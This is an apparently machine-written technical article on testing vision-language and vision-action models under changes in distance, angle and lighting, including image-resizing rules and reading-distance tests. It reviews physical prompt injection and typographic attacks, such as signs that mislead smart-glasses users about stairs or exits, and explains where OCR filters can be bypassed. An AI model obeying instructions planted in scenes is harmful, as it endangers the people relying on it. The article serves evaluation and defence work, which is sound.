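# Testing vision-language models under changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, and what the results mean for physical adversarial inputs

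## Physical adversarial inputs and the conditions they must survive

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. For example, a user can photograph a shop door and ask when the shop opens, and the model will answer from the hours on the sign. An encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the user's question. The same language model therefore processes both the words in the picture and the words the user typed. This lets the model read opening hours, but it also gives anyone who can put up a sign some chance of influencing the answer.

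A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model that output robot actions as text. A typical VLA receives the current camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and, if it controls an arm, the positions of the arm's joints. It returns a short sequence of movements. Most VLAs keep no record of earlier images, so their movements depend heavily on the current ones. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists three ways to turn a VLM into a VLA: train the language model to output actions as text, attach a separate output module for actions, or let the VLM plan and have a second controller produce the movements. With a second controller, a mistake in the VLM's plan causes the robot to move incorrectly.

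Both kinds of model now take input from moving cameras. Manufacturers shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to research firm Omdia's figures in Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has been testing cars with its second-generation VLA in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026). NVIDIA announced a driving VLA with 34 billion parameters in August, and 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026) describes how engineers will compress it to about 2 billion to fit in a car. Testing the large model would not establish how accurately the compressed one interprets images. Drones and robot arms are the other main platforms for these models.

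### Text, patterns and light

A physical adversarial input is something a person puts into a real scene to make a model err. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these "physically realizable attacks" and gives two early examples: printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs that misled a sign classifier. VLMs, unlike those two targets, can read sentences, so attackers can also use readable text against them.

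Text in a scene can mislead a model in two ways, and a single notice can do both. In a typographic attack, readable text misleads the model about what the image shows, as when a handwritten label on an object names a different object. *SCAM* (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of such attacks. In a physical prompt injection, the model treats the text as an instruction.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a model err when the patch is in view. To a person it may look like meaningless texture. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes patches by the attacker's goal, which can be to cause a particular wrong label, to cause any wrong label, or to keep a detector from detecting an object.

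Light affects how a camera sees every other physical attack, but it can also be an attack itself, with nothing printed. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) review attacks that used projectors, lasers, shadows and reflections, and then test a small triangle of coloured light. When they edited the triangle into 300 photographs, the accuracy of one version of CLIP, a model that matches images to labels, fell from 93% to 11%.

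Studies usually measure all of these by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends on the rule for scoring a trial. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, count a success whenever the attacker's target word appears in the output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, use a stricter rule. For a sign meant to reverse the direction of an exit, the attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. If a model warns its user that a suspicious notice contains an instruction to stop, that helpful answer counts as a successful attack under the word-matching rule but not under the stricter one. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, although the two rules probably give closer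 results in tasks where the model can only pick from a fixed list of actions.

The attack's success rate should also be compared with the model's error rate when no attack is present. The CLIP model above mislabelled 7% of the photographs with no triangle in them, and the attack did not cause those errors.

### A fixed object and a moving camera

An attacker who edits a digital image controls every pixel the edit touches and knows which picture the model will receive. An attacker who tapes a sheet of paper to a wall controls the sheet, but not the camera that captures it or the distance, angle and lighting at which it is seen. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the device. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) assume one who knows the general scene but not the exact image the camera will take. NIST similarly notes that an attack on object detectors had to survive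 changes in distance, angle and lighting, as well as the limits of the camera.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) gives longer distances, severe changes of scale and the weather as reasons why a printed pattern works less well against an overhead camera than against one on the ground.

Pasting a pattern into photographs at different sizes and brightnesses goes some way towards imitating all this. But Yuan and Zhang warn that a pasted pattern can keep its front-facing look in views where a real sheet would be slanted, partly hidden or too small to matter. They propose to measure an "operational envelope" instead. Write $\theta$ for one set of viewing conditions (a distance, a direction, a camera setting), $\Theta$ for all the conditions under study, and $S(\theta)=1$ if the attack succeeds under $\theta$. The envelope is then

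$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}.$$

A single successful photograph proves that the envelope contains one point. It may contain very little else.

Movement can also help an attack. As a vehicle drives towards a sign, its camera captures the sign from shorter and shorter distances, and the writing appears larger. A low success rate at four metres is therefore weak evidence about the whole approach. This matters more when a single error can cause the harm, such as a wrong "stop" that halts a car, than when the harm takes a string of errors, such as leading the car to the wrong building.

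### From the scene to the action

An attack that uses a notice on a wall to change a robot's movement has to get through every step from the notice to the movement.

The camera first turns light from the scene into pixels. Distance determines how many pixels each letter in the scene covers, and an oblique view squeezes the letters together. Dim light weakens contrast and adds noise, and if the camera compensates with a longer exposure, motion smears the text. Most systems then shrink or crop the photograph before the model receives it. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a 12-megapixel camera (박, 2026, *AI 안경 420만대 팔렸다…메타 독주 속 '안경 전쟁' 본격화*), but a tester cannot tell from that figure how many pixels reach the model. The model then recognises things in the remaining image, such as letters, stairs or a person. Finally, a VLM gives an answer, or a VLA moves a motor. With smart glasses,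 the wearer then hears the answer and decides whether to act on it.

Distance, viewing angle and lighting mostly affect how well the system captures and recognises what is in view, whether or not an attacker put it there. A room too dark for the model to read an attacker's notice is also too dark for it to read an exit sign. How the model responds to text it has recognised depends mostly on its training and its developer's instructions.

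### Not reading and not obeying

One of Li and colleagues' scenarios shows why the two need separate measurements. A visually impaired person wearing smart glasses asks whether it is safe to walk ahead. A staircase is in front of them, and a notice beside it misdescribes the path.

Suppose the glasses answer correctly that there are stairs. The notice may have been too far away for the model to read, while the much larger staircase was still easy to recognise. Or the model may have read every word of the notice and still based its answer on the stairs. The wearer hears the same answer in both cases, and a tester records the same failed attack. But in the first case the attack may succeed once the wearer takes three more steps or buys glasses with a better camera, whereas in the second the model has a good chance of still answering correctly.

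For attacks that depend on text, a rough formula separates the two:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{read}).$$

An attack success rate of 20% could come from a model that always reads the notice and obeys it one time in five. It could equally come from a model that reads it one time in five and always obeys. Moving the camera closer would do nothing to the first model and could be disastrous for the second. (The formula ignores partial reading, and it does not apply to patches and light, which never need reading.)

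There is good evidence that models can read an instruction in an image without following it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) rendered documents containing commands as images, and measured separately whether models could transcribe a command and whether they carried it out. For two types of command, one of Alibaba's Qwen models carried out 0% and 3.7% of those it had transcribed correctly. It carried out a third type on most images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six VLMs two harmless but contradictory instructions, one typed and one inside an image, in 420 queries per model. Every model favoured the typed instruction, by a factor ranging from 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Both studies rendered the text directly into the image, without a camera, so their results apply to the second factor of the formula. The first still needs to be tested in real scenes.

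The first factor, whether the model can read the text, is tricky to measure. The obvious method is to ask the model to transcribe the text, but that request is an instruction that competes with the one on the page. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, the researchers supplied one type of command as plain text and asked the model only to report the words, but it executed the command in 89 of 90 responses. Scoring those responses as "could not read it" would be wrong, because the model had to read the command to execute it.

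Human legibility ratings also can't replace tests on the model. Ling and colleagues had ten volunteers rate the legibility of the text in their images from 1 to 5. The volunteers still gave the text a 5 when it was rotated 45 degrees within the image, like a page tilted sideways, but the attack's success rate against GPT-4o in a simulated city fell from 92% to 43%. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' trouble with rotated text. That seems likely, though a transcription test on the same images would be needed to rule out the possibility that the model read the words but gave them less weight.

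If they are right, GPT-4o's resistance came partly from a defect. Ling and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they say was probably worse at reading text in images. Their attack succeeded in only 16% to 35% of simulated trials on that model, but in more than 70% on most of the others. Such accidental protection is a poor safeguard, because the same weakness leaves the user without help at a real warning sign, and developers work hard to remove it. Both models date from 2024, and their successors may well have lost this protection.

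Better reading helps the user, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also helps the attacker. Li and colleagues found larger models generally easier to mislead. In their photographs from smart glasses, attacks at one metre succeeded 67% of the time against Qwen3-VL-235B and 7% of the time against the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But those models also differ in generation and training, and a success rate alone cannot show that reading made the difference. *SCAM* found nearly the opposite, that VLMs with larger language models understood text in images better and were less easily misled by it. The tasks differ, since *SCAM* used misleading words on or near objects while many of Li and colleagues' notices gave instructions. Both results are also compatible with the formula, because better reading raises the first factor but a more capable model may have a lower second one. The net effect has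 to be measured for each model, and again after an upgrade.

### Two ranges to compare

A tester therefore has to find the range of distances, angles and light levels over which the system does its job, and the range over which an attack, or a defence against one, works.

The range of conditions in which the system recognises objects correctly should cover those in which its makers intend it to work. The range in which an adversarial input can affect the system matters mainly where it overlaps with the first. For example, a pair of glasses might recognise a staircase from six metres but read the notice beside it only from two. The wearer then gets four metres of correct warnings before the notice can interfere. If poor light cuts the recognition of stairs to two metres but the notice stays legible because it hangs under a lamp, the wearer loses those four metres of warnings. Testers would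 need to measure both ranges to find this problem.

Defences also work only within a limited range of distances. One common design uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and transcribes text in an image, to blot out suspicious writing before the VLM receives the picture. If the VLM can read from farther away than the OCR software can, a notice at a distance between the two limits will get past the filter and still be legible to the model. Farther out, where neither can read the notice, the attack fails with or without the filter, so a test at that distance would give the filter a perfect score even though it had no effect.

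## Working out how many pixels reach the model

Whether a model can read a sign depends first on how many pixels of the sign it receives. A tester can calculate that number before taking any photographs, using the size of the letters, the distance, the camera's field of view and the resizing rule of the service that runs the model. The result helps the tester choose which distances to test and distinguish attacks that failed because the model could not read the text from attacks where it read the text but did not follow it.

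### Distance and angle

Light from the top and bottom of a letter crosses in the lens and lands on the sensor. This makes two triangles of the same shape, a large one in front of the lens and a small one behind it, so

$$h = f\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

where $h$ is the height of the letter in pixels, $H$ its real height, $Z$ its distance from the camera and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the letters.

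The focal length in pixels is not the figure in millimetres printed on a lens. It follows from the width of the image in pixels, $W$, and the horizontal field of view, $\alpha$:

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

For a photo 4000 pixels wide with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, $f$ is about 2,856. Manufacturers often quote the field of view along the diagonal, in which case $W$ must also be the diagonal (5000 pixels for a 4000 × 3000 photo). Treating a 70-degree diagonal field of view as horizontal would make every predicted letter 20% too small. A safer way to find $f$ is to photograph a metre rule at a known distance, count the pixels it covers, multiply by the distance and divide by the rule's length. This also accounts for cropping by video modes and image stabilisation, which often narrows the field of view.

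The formula assumes a lens that keeps straight lines straight, and $Z$ is the distance along the direction the camera points. With a fisheye lens, the size of a letter also depends on where in the frame it appears, so the tester has to measure it at several positions.

A sign turned by an angle $\theta$ about its vertical axis keeps roughly the same height in the image but loses width:

$$w = f\,\frac{B\cos\theta}{Z}$$

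Here $B$ is the real width of a letter and $w$ its width in pixels. The factor $\cos\theta$ is 0.71 at 45 degrees, 0.50 at 60 and 0.26 at 75, so most of the loss comes at steep angles. For a drone looking down at a sign on a wall, the factor applies to letter height instead. On a wide sign at close range, the near end also looks larger than the far end. If a sign one metre wide stands at 60 degrees with its centre two metres away, the letters at the near edge appear about 55% taller than those at the far edge, so a single figure for the whole sign would be misleading.

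### Resizing by the service

These formulas give the size of the letters in the original photo. The model often receives a smaller copy, because online services shrink large images, usually without telling the user. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the resizing rules for seven models from four vendors. The services measure images in tokens, the units a model processes. For most of the services, a token covers a fixed square of pixels, so a limit on tokens also limits pixels. The token counts predicted by these rules matched those the services reported for every image of printed text that the services accepted.

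Claude models from version 4.7 on shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens of 28 × 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* confirms both limits and gives lower ones, 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens, for older models. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that calculates the final size, which for a 4000 × 3000 photo is 2212 × 1659, the same size Vohra and Xu found. The token limit sets the size of nearly all ordinary photos. A tester who assumed that the 4000 × 3000 photo would be 2,576 pixels wide after resizing would overestimate the pixel dimensions of every letter in it by 16%.

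Gemini caps an image at 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens depending on a setting, with 1,120 as the default, but Google's documentation page *Media resolution* does not give the equivalent in pixels. Vohra and Xu used reading tests to estimate the pixel size. If text has to be twice as tall to be readable on a large image as on a small one, the service has probably halved the large image's width and height. Their results suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash shrinks a 4000 × 3000 photo to about 2,300 pixels wide at the default setting. The true width may be lower, because the smallest text in the test was only slightly smaller than the smallest Flash could read.

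Google allots video frames far fewer tokens than still photos, with 70 per frame by default and 280 at the high setting. A still photo capped at 280 tokens keeps a width of about 1,300 pixels, so a 70-token frame would keep roughly 650 if frames follow the same pattern. A distance limit measured on still photos may therefore not hold for a device that sends video.

Vohra and Xu found that OpenAI's default setting for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol keeps images at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. A 7680 × 4320 photo needs 32,400, so the service returns an error. The "high" setting instead shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. OpenAI's guide does not cover these two models, but it describes the same behaviour for GPT-6 Astra.

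Rejected photos can badly distort test results. In Vohra and Xu's questions about real photos, OpenAI's default rejected the photo for 215 of 601 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79.0% of the remaining questions correctly, but its score was only 50.7% when rejected photos counted as wrong answers. In an attack study, counting each rejected photo as a failed attack would make the model look more resistant than it is.

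Anthropic also rejects images sent to Claude that exceed 8,000 pixels on a side, and it applies a stricter limit to every image once a request contains more than 20. Images from earlier in a conversation count toward the 20 if the program sends them again, so a tester who runs a series of large photos as one conversation may get answers for the first 20 and errors after that. Photos of up to 3,000 pixels on each side avoid the problem.

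The number of pixels that reach Qwen, an open model that many companies can run, depends on the host. The host Vohra and Xu used allows 16,384 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 12-megapixel photo arrives at nearly full size. Qwen's own developer sets a lower default. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* lists a default of about 2.6 million pixels for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7, with the full 16,384 tokens available only on request. Code in Alibaba Cloud's newer Chinese guide applies the same default to Qwen3.8, which shrinks a 4000 × 3000 photo to 1856 × 1376. Two laboratories could therefore test Qwen3.8 on identical photos and report the same model name, even though the model received images about twice as wide in one test as in the other.

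### A worked example

In the 4000 × 3000 photo with a 70-degree field of view, a sign's 5 cm capital letters are 2,856 × 0.05 ÷ 5 ≈ 29 pixels tall at a distance of 5 m. Claude scales the photo by a factor of 0.553, to a width of 2,212 pixels, which reduces the letters to about 16 pixels. At 10 m, the letters are 14 pixels tall in the photo and about 8 when they reach the model.

The table shows the same calculation for other services. The received sizes come from Vohra and Xu, except those for Qwen3.8 on Alibaba Cloud and GPT-4o, which follow from the companies' published rules. The widths for Gemini are estimates.

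| Model and setting | Width received (pixels) | Letter height at 5 m (pixels) | Letter height at 10 m (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 | 29 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, host used by Vohra and Xu | 4,000 | 29 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | about 3,400 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8, Alibaba Cloud default | 1,856 | 13 | 7 |
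| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1,824 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,270 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, high or default | 1,024 | 7 | 4 |

The last row matters for interpreting older attack studies because Ling and colleagues, among others, tested GPT-4o. Letters in the same 12-megapixel photo are four times as tall, in pixels, when they reach GPT-6.1 Sol as when they reach GPT-4o. If an attack on GPT-4o stopped working at some distance because the letters were too small, a newer model might still read them from much farther away.

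If each letter on the sign is 3.5 cm wide, it reaches Claude about 11 pixels wide when seen head-on at 5 m. Turning the sign by 60 degrees reduces the width to about 5.5 pixels, while the height stays at about 16. At 10 m and 60 degrees, the letter is about 8 pixels tall and just under 3 wide, which leaves very little room for the two uprights of an H and the gap between them. Cap height alone would not show this loss of width. A letter at 5 m and 60 degrees is as narrow as one seen head-on at 10 m but twice as tall, and only a test can show which of the two a model reads better.

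The same calculation can predict the distance at which a model will begin to fail to read text. With the received width in place of $W$, the focal length for Claude is about 1,580 pixels, so 5 cm letters are $79/Z$ pixels tall, with $Z$ in metres. Dividing 79 by a model's readable size, the cap height in pixels at which it reads text correctly half the time, gives the predicted distance in metres.

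Once a photo is larger than the service's limit, extra megapixels don't change these numbers. An 8000 × 6000 photo with the same field of view also reaches Claude at 2212 × 1659, and its letters are no taller than those from the 12-megapixel camera. Using a lens with a narrower field of view helps, as does cropping the photo before sending it. If an application cuts the 4000 × 3000 photo into four slightly overlapping quarters, Claude receives each quarter at full size and the letters at 5 m stay 29 pixels tall. A tester who sends whole photos to the model would underestimate how far away that application can read a sign or an attacker's notice.

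The documented limits on image size also change. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, an earlier version of its current guide, listed a maximum of 1,536 patches per image for GPT-5.2. The current version lists 6,144, with a maximum side of 2,048 pixels. The example photo would reach the model 1,408 pixels wide under the earlier limit and 2,048 under the current one, making the letters at 5 m 10 or 15 pixels tall. OpenAI may have changed the service or corrected its guide, but in either case the model's name alone isn't enough to work out what image the model received.

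### What the pixel count leaves out

The calculation gives the most detail the image could contain. Several physical effects reduce that detail, so a letter can cover 16 pixels and still be unreadable.

A lens focuses sharply at only one distance. Light from a point at any other distance spreads into a small disc on the sensor, and a wider lens opening makes the disc larger. Suppose the camera in the example has a 2 mm opening and has focused on a hand half a metre away. A point on the sign at 5 m then becomes a disc about 10 pixels across, which is wider than the strokes of a 29-pixel letter.

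Motion blur occurs when the image moves across the sensor during an exposure. When a camera moves sideways at speed $v$ during an exposure of length $t$, a point at distance $Z$ smears over $fvt/Z$ pixels. At walking pace (1.4 m/s), with an exposure of 1/50 of a second and the sign 5 m away, the smear is 16 pixels. If the wearer's head turns at a moderate 30 degrees per second, the smear grows to 30 pixels regardless of distance, which is more than the height of the letters. Shrinking the photo afterwards does not restore legibility, because it shrinks the letters and the smear alike.

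Some noise is unavoidable because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. The camera's electronics add more noise. Cameras smooth the picture to make the noise less visible, but this can also erase thin strokes.

Exposure matters because a pixel records plain white once it exceeds its charge limit, and detail in the darkest areas is lost in noise. Automatic exposure usually balances the whole scene, so a sign in a dark doorway on a sunny street may come out nearly black even though a person standing there could read it easily.

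Contrast is the difference in brightness between the letters and their background. One common measure divides that difference by the sum of the two brightnesses. The result is 0.88 for white paper that reflects 80% of the light and black ink that reflects 5%. Glare reduces contrast because a glossy surface reflects a lamp or window like a mirror, which adds roughly the same amount of light to ink and paper. If the added light is as bright as the paper was, the contrast drops to 0.31. A step to the side can remove the glare, since the reflection leaves the surface mainly in one direction.

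JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. The edges of small letters consist largely of fine patterns. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read and that repeated compression adds to the damage. A photo may well go through several rounds of compression on its way from the camera through a phone app to the service.

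### Four ways to produce test images

Editing existing images takes the least work. A short program can shrink, slant or darken a photo thousands of times while everything else stays the same, so any change in the model's answers comes from the edit. Zhao and colleagues used this method when they added a triangle of light to photographs. But a shrunken close-up is usually cleaner than a real photo from far away, because shrinking averages out noise and the close-up was in focus. Similarly, darkening a daylight photo doesn't add the noise and motion blur of a real photo taken at dusk, so the results will probably overstate how well a model works in the dark. Editing the camera's raw data and adding realistic noise reduces the error, but requires first measuring how noisy the camera is.

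A simulator draws the whole scene from a 3D model. Someone has to build or buy the scene, but the tester can then place the camera at exact distances and angles and put a robot in danger without breaking anything. The simulator can also update the view as the model acts. When a VLA turns left, the next image shows the view from the left, so the tester can see whether one misread sign leads to a collision or the robot recovers. The main omissions are the optics of a real camera and the irregularities of real surfaces, unless somebody models them. The simulator's image of the sign also has a limited number of pixels, and if there are too few, the letters look blurred at close range regardless of which model is being tested.

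In reconstruction, the tester photographs a real place from many positions, and software uses the photos to build a 3D model from which it can draw new views. Yuan and Zhang use this approach in *AdvScene*. It requires careful photography, a lot of computing and some real photos held back to check the result. The reconstructed scene looks more like the actual place than a simulated scene does, but it normally keeps the lighting from the day of the photos. Views far from the original camera positions tend to be poor, and small print may blur even when the walls and furniture look convincing.

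The most direct method is to print the sign, put it up and photograph it with the actual device, as Li and colleagues did with smart glasses. The images then contain every effect described above, in the right combination. But six distances, five angles, four light levels, ten signs and three repeats make 3,600 photos, which take 30 hours at 30 seconds each. Daylight changes during those hours, the printer may alter the colours, and the results apply to the places and cameras the tester chose.

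A sensible plan is to cover the full range of conditions with edited or simulated images, then photograph a small share of the same conditions. If the model performs equally well on the real photos and their artificial counterparts, that is some reason to trust the artificial results for the other conditions. If it does worse on the real photos, the gap shows how much the artificial images overstated its performance.

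### What to record for every image

Someone else can check or reuse a result only if the tester has kept the conditions of each photo, including those that seemed constant at the time. The minimum is:

- The distance from the lens to the centre of the sign, and the real height of the letters.
- The viewing angle, with a note of whether the sign was turned sideways or tilted up or down, and any in-plane rotation.
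- The light level in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. The tester should hold the meter against the sign, facing outwards, because the light where the camera stands can be quite different. The position of lamps and windows belongs here too, since a lux figure does not reveal glare.
- The camera settings: field of view or zoom, exposure time, sensitivity (ISO), lens opening and focus distance.
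- The size sent: width and height in pixels after any cropping, the file format and the compression quality.
- The size received, with the model version, the host, the resolution setting, the date and any error message.

Much of this information is in the metadata that a camera stores in the photo file, but the tester should copy it out before an app strips it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Claude and OpenAI's models don't receive this metadata, so leaving it in the file does not give the model a hint.

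The services do not normally report the size of the image the model received, but the tester can calculate it and check it against the token count on the bill. A 4000 × 3000 photo should use about 14,100 tokens at GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting and about 2,900 at "high", so it is easy to tell which setting was used. This check does not work for Gemini, which uses 1,064 tokens for a 4:3 image at the default setting, regardless of its size. For Claude, Anthropic lets developers mark an image so that the service returns an error instead of shrinking it. A tester who resizes the photos beforehand and sets this option knows exactly how many pixels the model received.

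## Measuring how far away a model can read

To predict a reading distance, a tester needs the model's readable size and the height of the letters in the image the model receives. The tester has to measure the readable size, and the result depends heavily on the test material. Current models can read clean, computer-drawn text about 5 pixels high, but the same models start to lose accuracy at about 20 pixels when the text is on a package filmed by someone walking away from it.

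### A test with random codes

A reading test needs text that the model cannot guess. If a model reports "EXIT" for a blurred sign above a door, it may have guessed from the door. Sharp text can also mislead a tester, because some models correct what they read. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on fully legible pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. When a word's letters were scrambled, Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, wrote the correctly spelled word 27% of the time. Conventional OCR programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did this.

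Vohra and Xu used random five-character codes. They excluded characters that are easy to confuse, such as the letter O and zero, which left 22 to choose from, so a random guess would be right about once in five million tries. Each code appeared in black on a small white label, with a thick red ring around it so that the model did not have to search for it. The model had to return the five characters exactly, indicate whether it could read them and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

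The codes came in ten cap heights from 4 to 128 pixels, with 20 codes at each height. The range should run from text the model almost always reads to text it almost never reads. The tester then fits an S-shaped curve to the share of codes read correctly:

$$P(\text{read}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\ln h-\ln h_{50})}}$$

Here $h$ is the cap height, $h_{50}$ is the readable size (the height at which the curve crosses 50%), and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula uses the logarithm of the height because ratios matter more than differences. Halving the distance doubles the height, whether from 5 to 10 pixels or from 10 to 20.

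The same curve gives the size for any other success rate. The model reads 90% of the codes at $9^{1/k}$ times the readable size and 10% at the readable size divided by the same factor. Suppose a model has a readable size of 5 pixels and $k$ is 4, so the factor is 1.73. The 5 cm letters in the earlier example are $79/Z$ pixels tall in the image Claude receives at a distance of $Z$ metres, so the model would read 90% of codes at 9 m, half at 16 m and 10% at 27 m. A claim that a system can read a warning sign should rest on the 90% distance, but a claim that it cannot read an attacker's notice should rest on the 10% distance or beyond, because a camera that takes many pictures gives the model many chances to read it.

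The 50% point also depends on the length of the text. If errors on each character are independent, a model that reads half of all five-character codes correctly gets 87% of the characters right. At the same text size, it would almost certainly misread some characters in a long sentence, though it might still get the gist.

With twenty codes per size, the standard error near the 50% point is 11 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a pixel between two models means little.

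To run the test with a real camera, a tester can print the codes and photograph them from increasing distances. In *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology*, Feng, Ballem and colleagues (2026) moved a board of signs away from a phone and a pair of smart glasses in one-metre steps, from 1 to 7 m. They tested OCR programs, but the same setup suits a VLM equally well. Each distance needs a new code, and each photo needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model may repeat what it read in a closer photo.

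### Results on clean codes

Vohra and Xu gave seven models a test they call an eye exam, with the same text sizes printed on plain grey canvases of four sizes, from 1024 × 768 to 8000 × 6000 pixels. The table shows the readable text size on each canvas, in pixels of the original image. For three entries, either no S-shaped curve fitted the results or the fitted curve did not cross 50%, so the table gives the two tested sizes between which the share of correct reads passed 50%.

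| Model, at its default setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

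On the smallest canvas, every model had a readable size of 6 pixels or less. A figure such as 4.2 pixels is not very precise, because the only smaller text in the exam was 4 pixels tall.

For an 8K photo (7680 × 4320) at default settings, the fitted curves predict readable sizes of about 10 pixels for Qwen, 11 for Sonnet, and 13 for Haiku and both Gemini models. OpenAI's default setting rejects a photo of that size. Claude receives an 8K photo at about a third of its original width, so an 11-pixel letter is less than 4 pixels tall when it reaches Sonnet. The larger figures therefore don't mean that the models read worse in large photos. Anyone comparing readable sizes from different studies should check whether pixels were counted before or after resizing.

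### Where shrinking does not explain the result

If shrinking were the whole explanation, letters that cover the same number of tokens would be equally readable whatever canvas they started on. Vohra and Xu set two conditions for accepting this explanation. First, letter height in tokens had to predict the results better than height in original pixels by at least 10 points of AIC, a standard score for comparing statistical models. Second, the readable sizes in tokens had to agree within 25% across canvases.

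Height in tokens was the better predictor wherever a service shrinks images. But only Haiku and GPT-6 Luna at its "high" setting also met the second condition. Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol at "high" came close, with readable sizes that differed by 25% to 40% between canvases.

Vohra and Xu tested the resizing rule more directly on Claude by also shrinking the images to the lower limit that applies to older Claude models. This cut the width of the two largest canvases by a further factor of 1.74, so the readable size should have grown by the same factor. On the largest canvas, it grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest, it grew by a factor of only about 1.55 for both, so the rule gives a good but imperfect estimate.

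Gemini failed the second condition because its tokens do not cover a fixed number of pixels. At the default resolution, the smallest letters 3.8 Flash could read were 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 on the largest. Testers should therefore use the estimated image widths given earlier, not the token count, to predict what Gemini can read.

Qwen's result is harder to explain. Its host does not shrink the three smaller canvases, yet the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as they got larger. The canvases were plain grey, so competing text or objects cannot explain the rise. A readable size measured on small test images may therefore be too low for full camera frames, even when the host does not shrink them. Test images should have the same dimensions as the photos the device sends.

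### Text filmed while walking backwards

Results on real footage are less favourable. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) recruited 244 people to record objects with text on them, such as food packets, books and screens. For the videos, each person began with a readable close-up and then walked 5 to 10 steps backwards while filming. They sampled up to six frames per video, cropped each frame to the object and asked models to transcribe the text. They compared the answers with the text from the close-up, which a person had checked for every video in the test set. The median text height fell from 28 pixels in the first frame to 11 in the last.

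The main score, F1, combines the share of words in the text that the model reported with the share of the model's reported words that were in the text. A perfect transcription scores 1, and word order does not matter. Scores began to fall when the average text height dropped below about 20 pixels. Over all the test images, the strongest general models scored nearly the same, with Qwen3-VL-235B at 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K2.6 at 0.72. The comparison omits Claude because Anthropic's models declined to reproduce the long passages of copyrighted books in the test set.

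Tang and Shin also trained Hawkeye, a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, on similar videos. It matched the three large general-purpose models overall and beat them by 4 to 6 points on video frames with text of 20 pixels or less. Hawkeye had no better camera, so the large models had missed some legible detail. A future model might therefore read text from farther away with the same glasses.

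The same general models did much better on computer-drawn eye charts. Most read at least 90% of the characters correctly at sizes down to about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 27%. Older models failed at larger sizes, and GPT-4o's limit was 7.2 pixels.

*Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) found a similar limit for GPT-4o, which needed lower-case letters to be 6 to 7 pixels tall, and converted it into a reading distance for smart glasses that recorded about 26 pixels per degree of view. At half a metre, the lower-case letters of ordinary 12-point print were 6.7 pixels tall, which is barely enough. The human eye resolves the equivalent of about 60 pixels per degree, so with the same cut-off it could read the print from 1.2 m.

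### Why the thresholds differ fourfold

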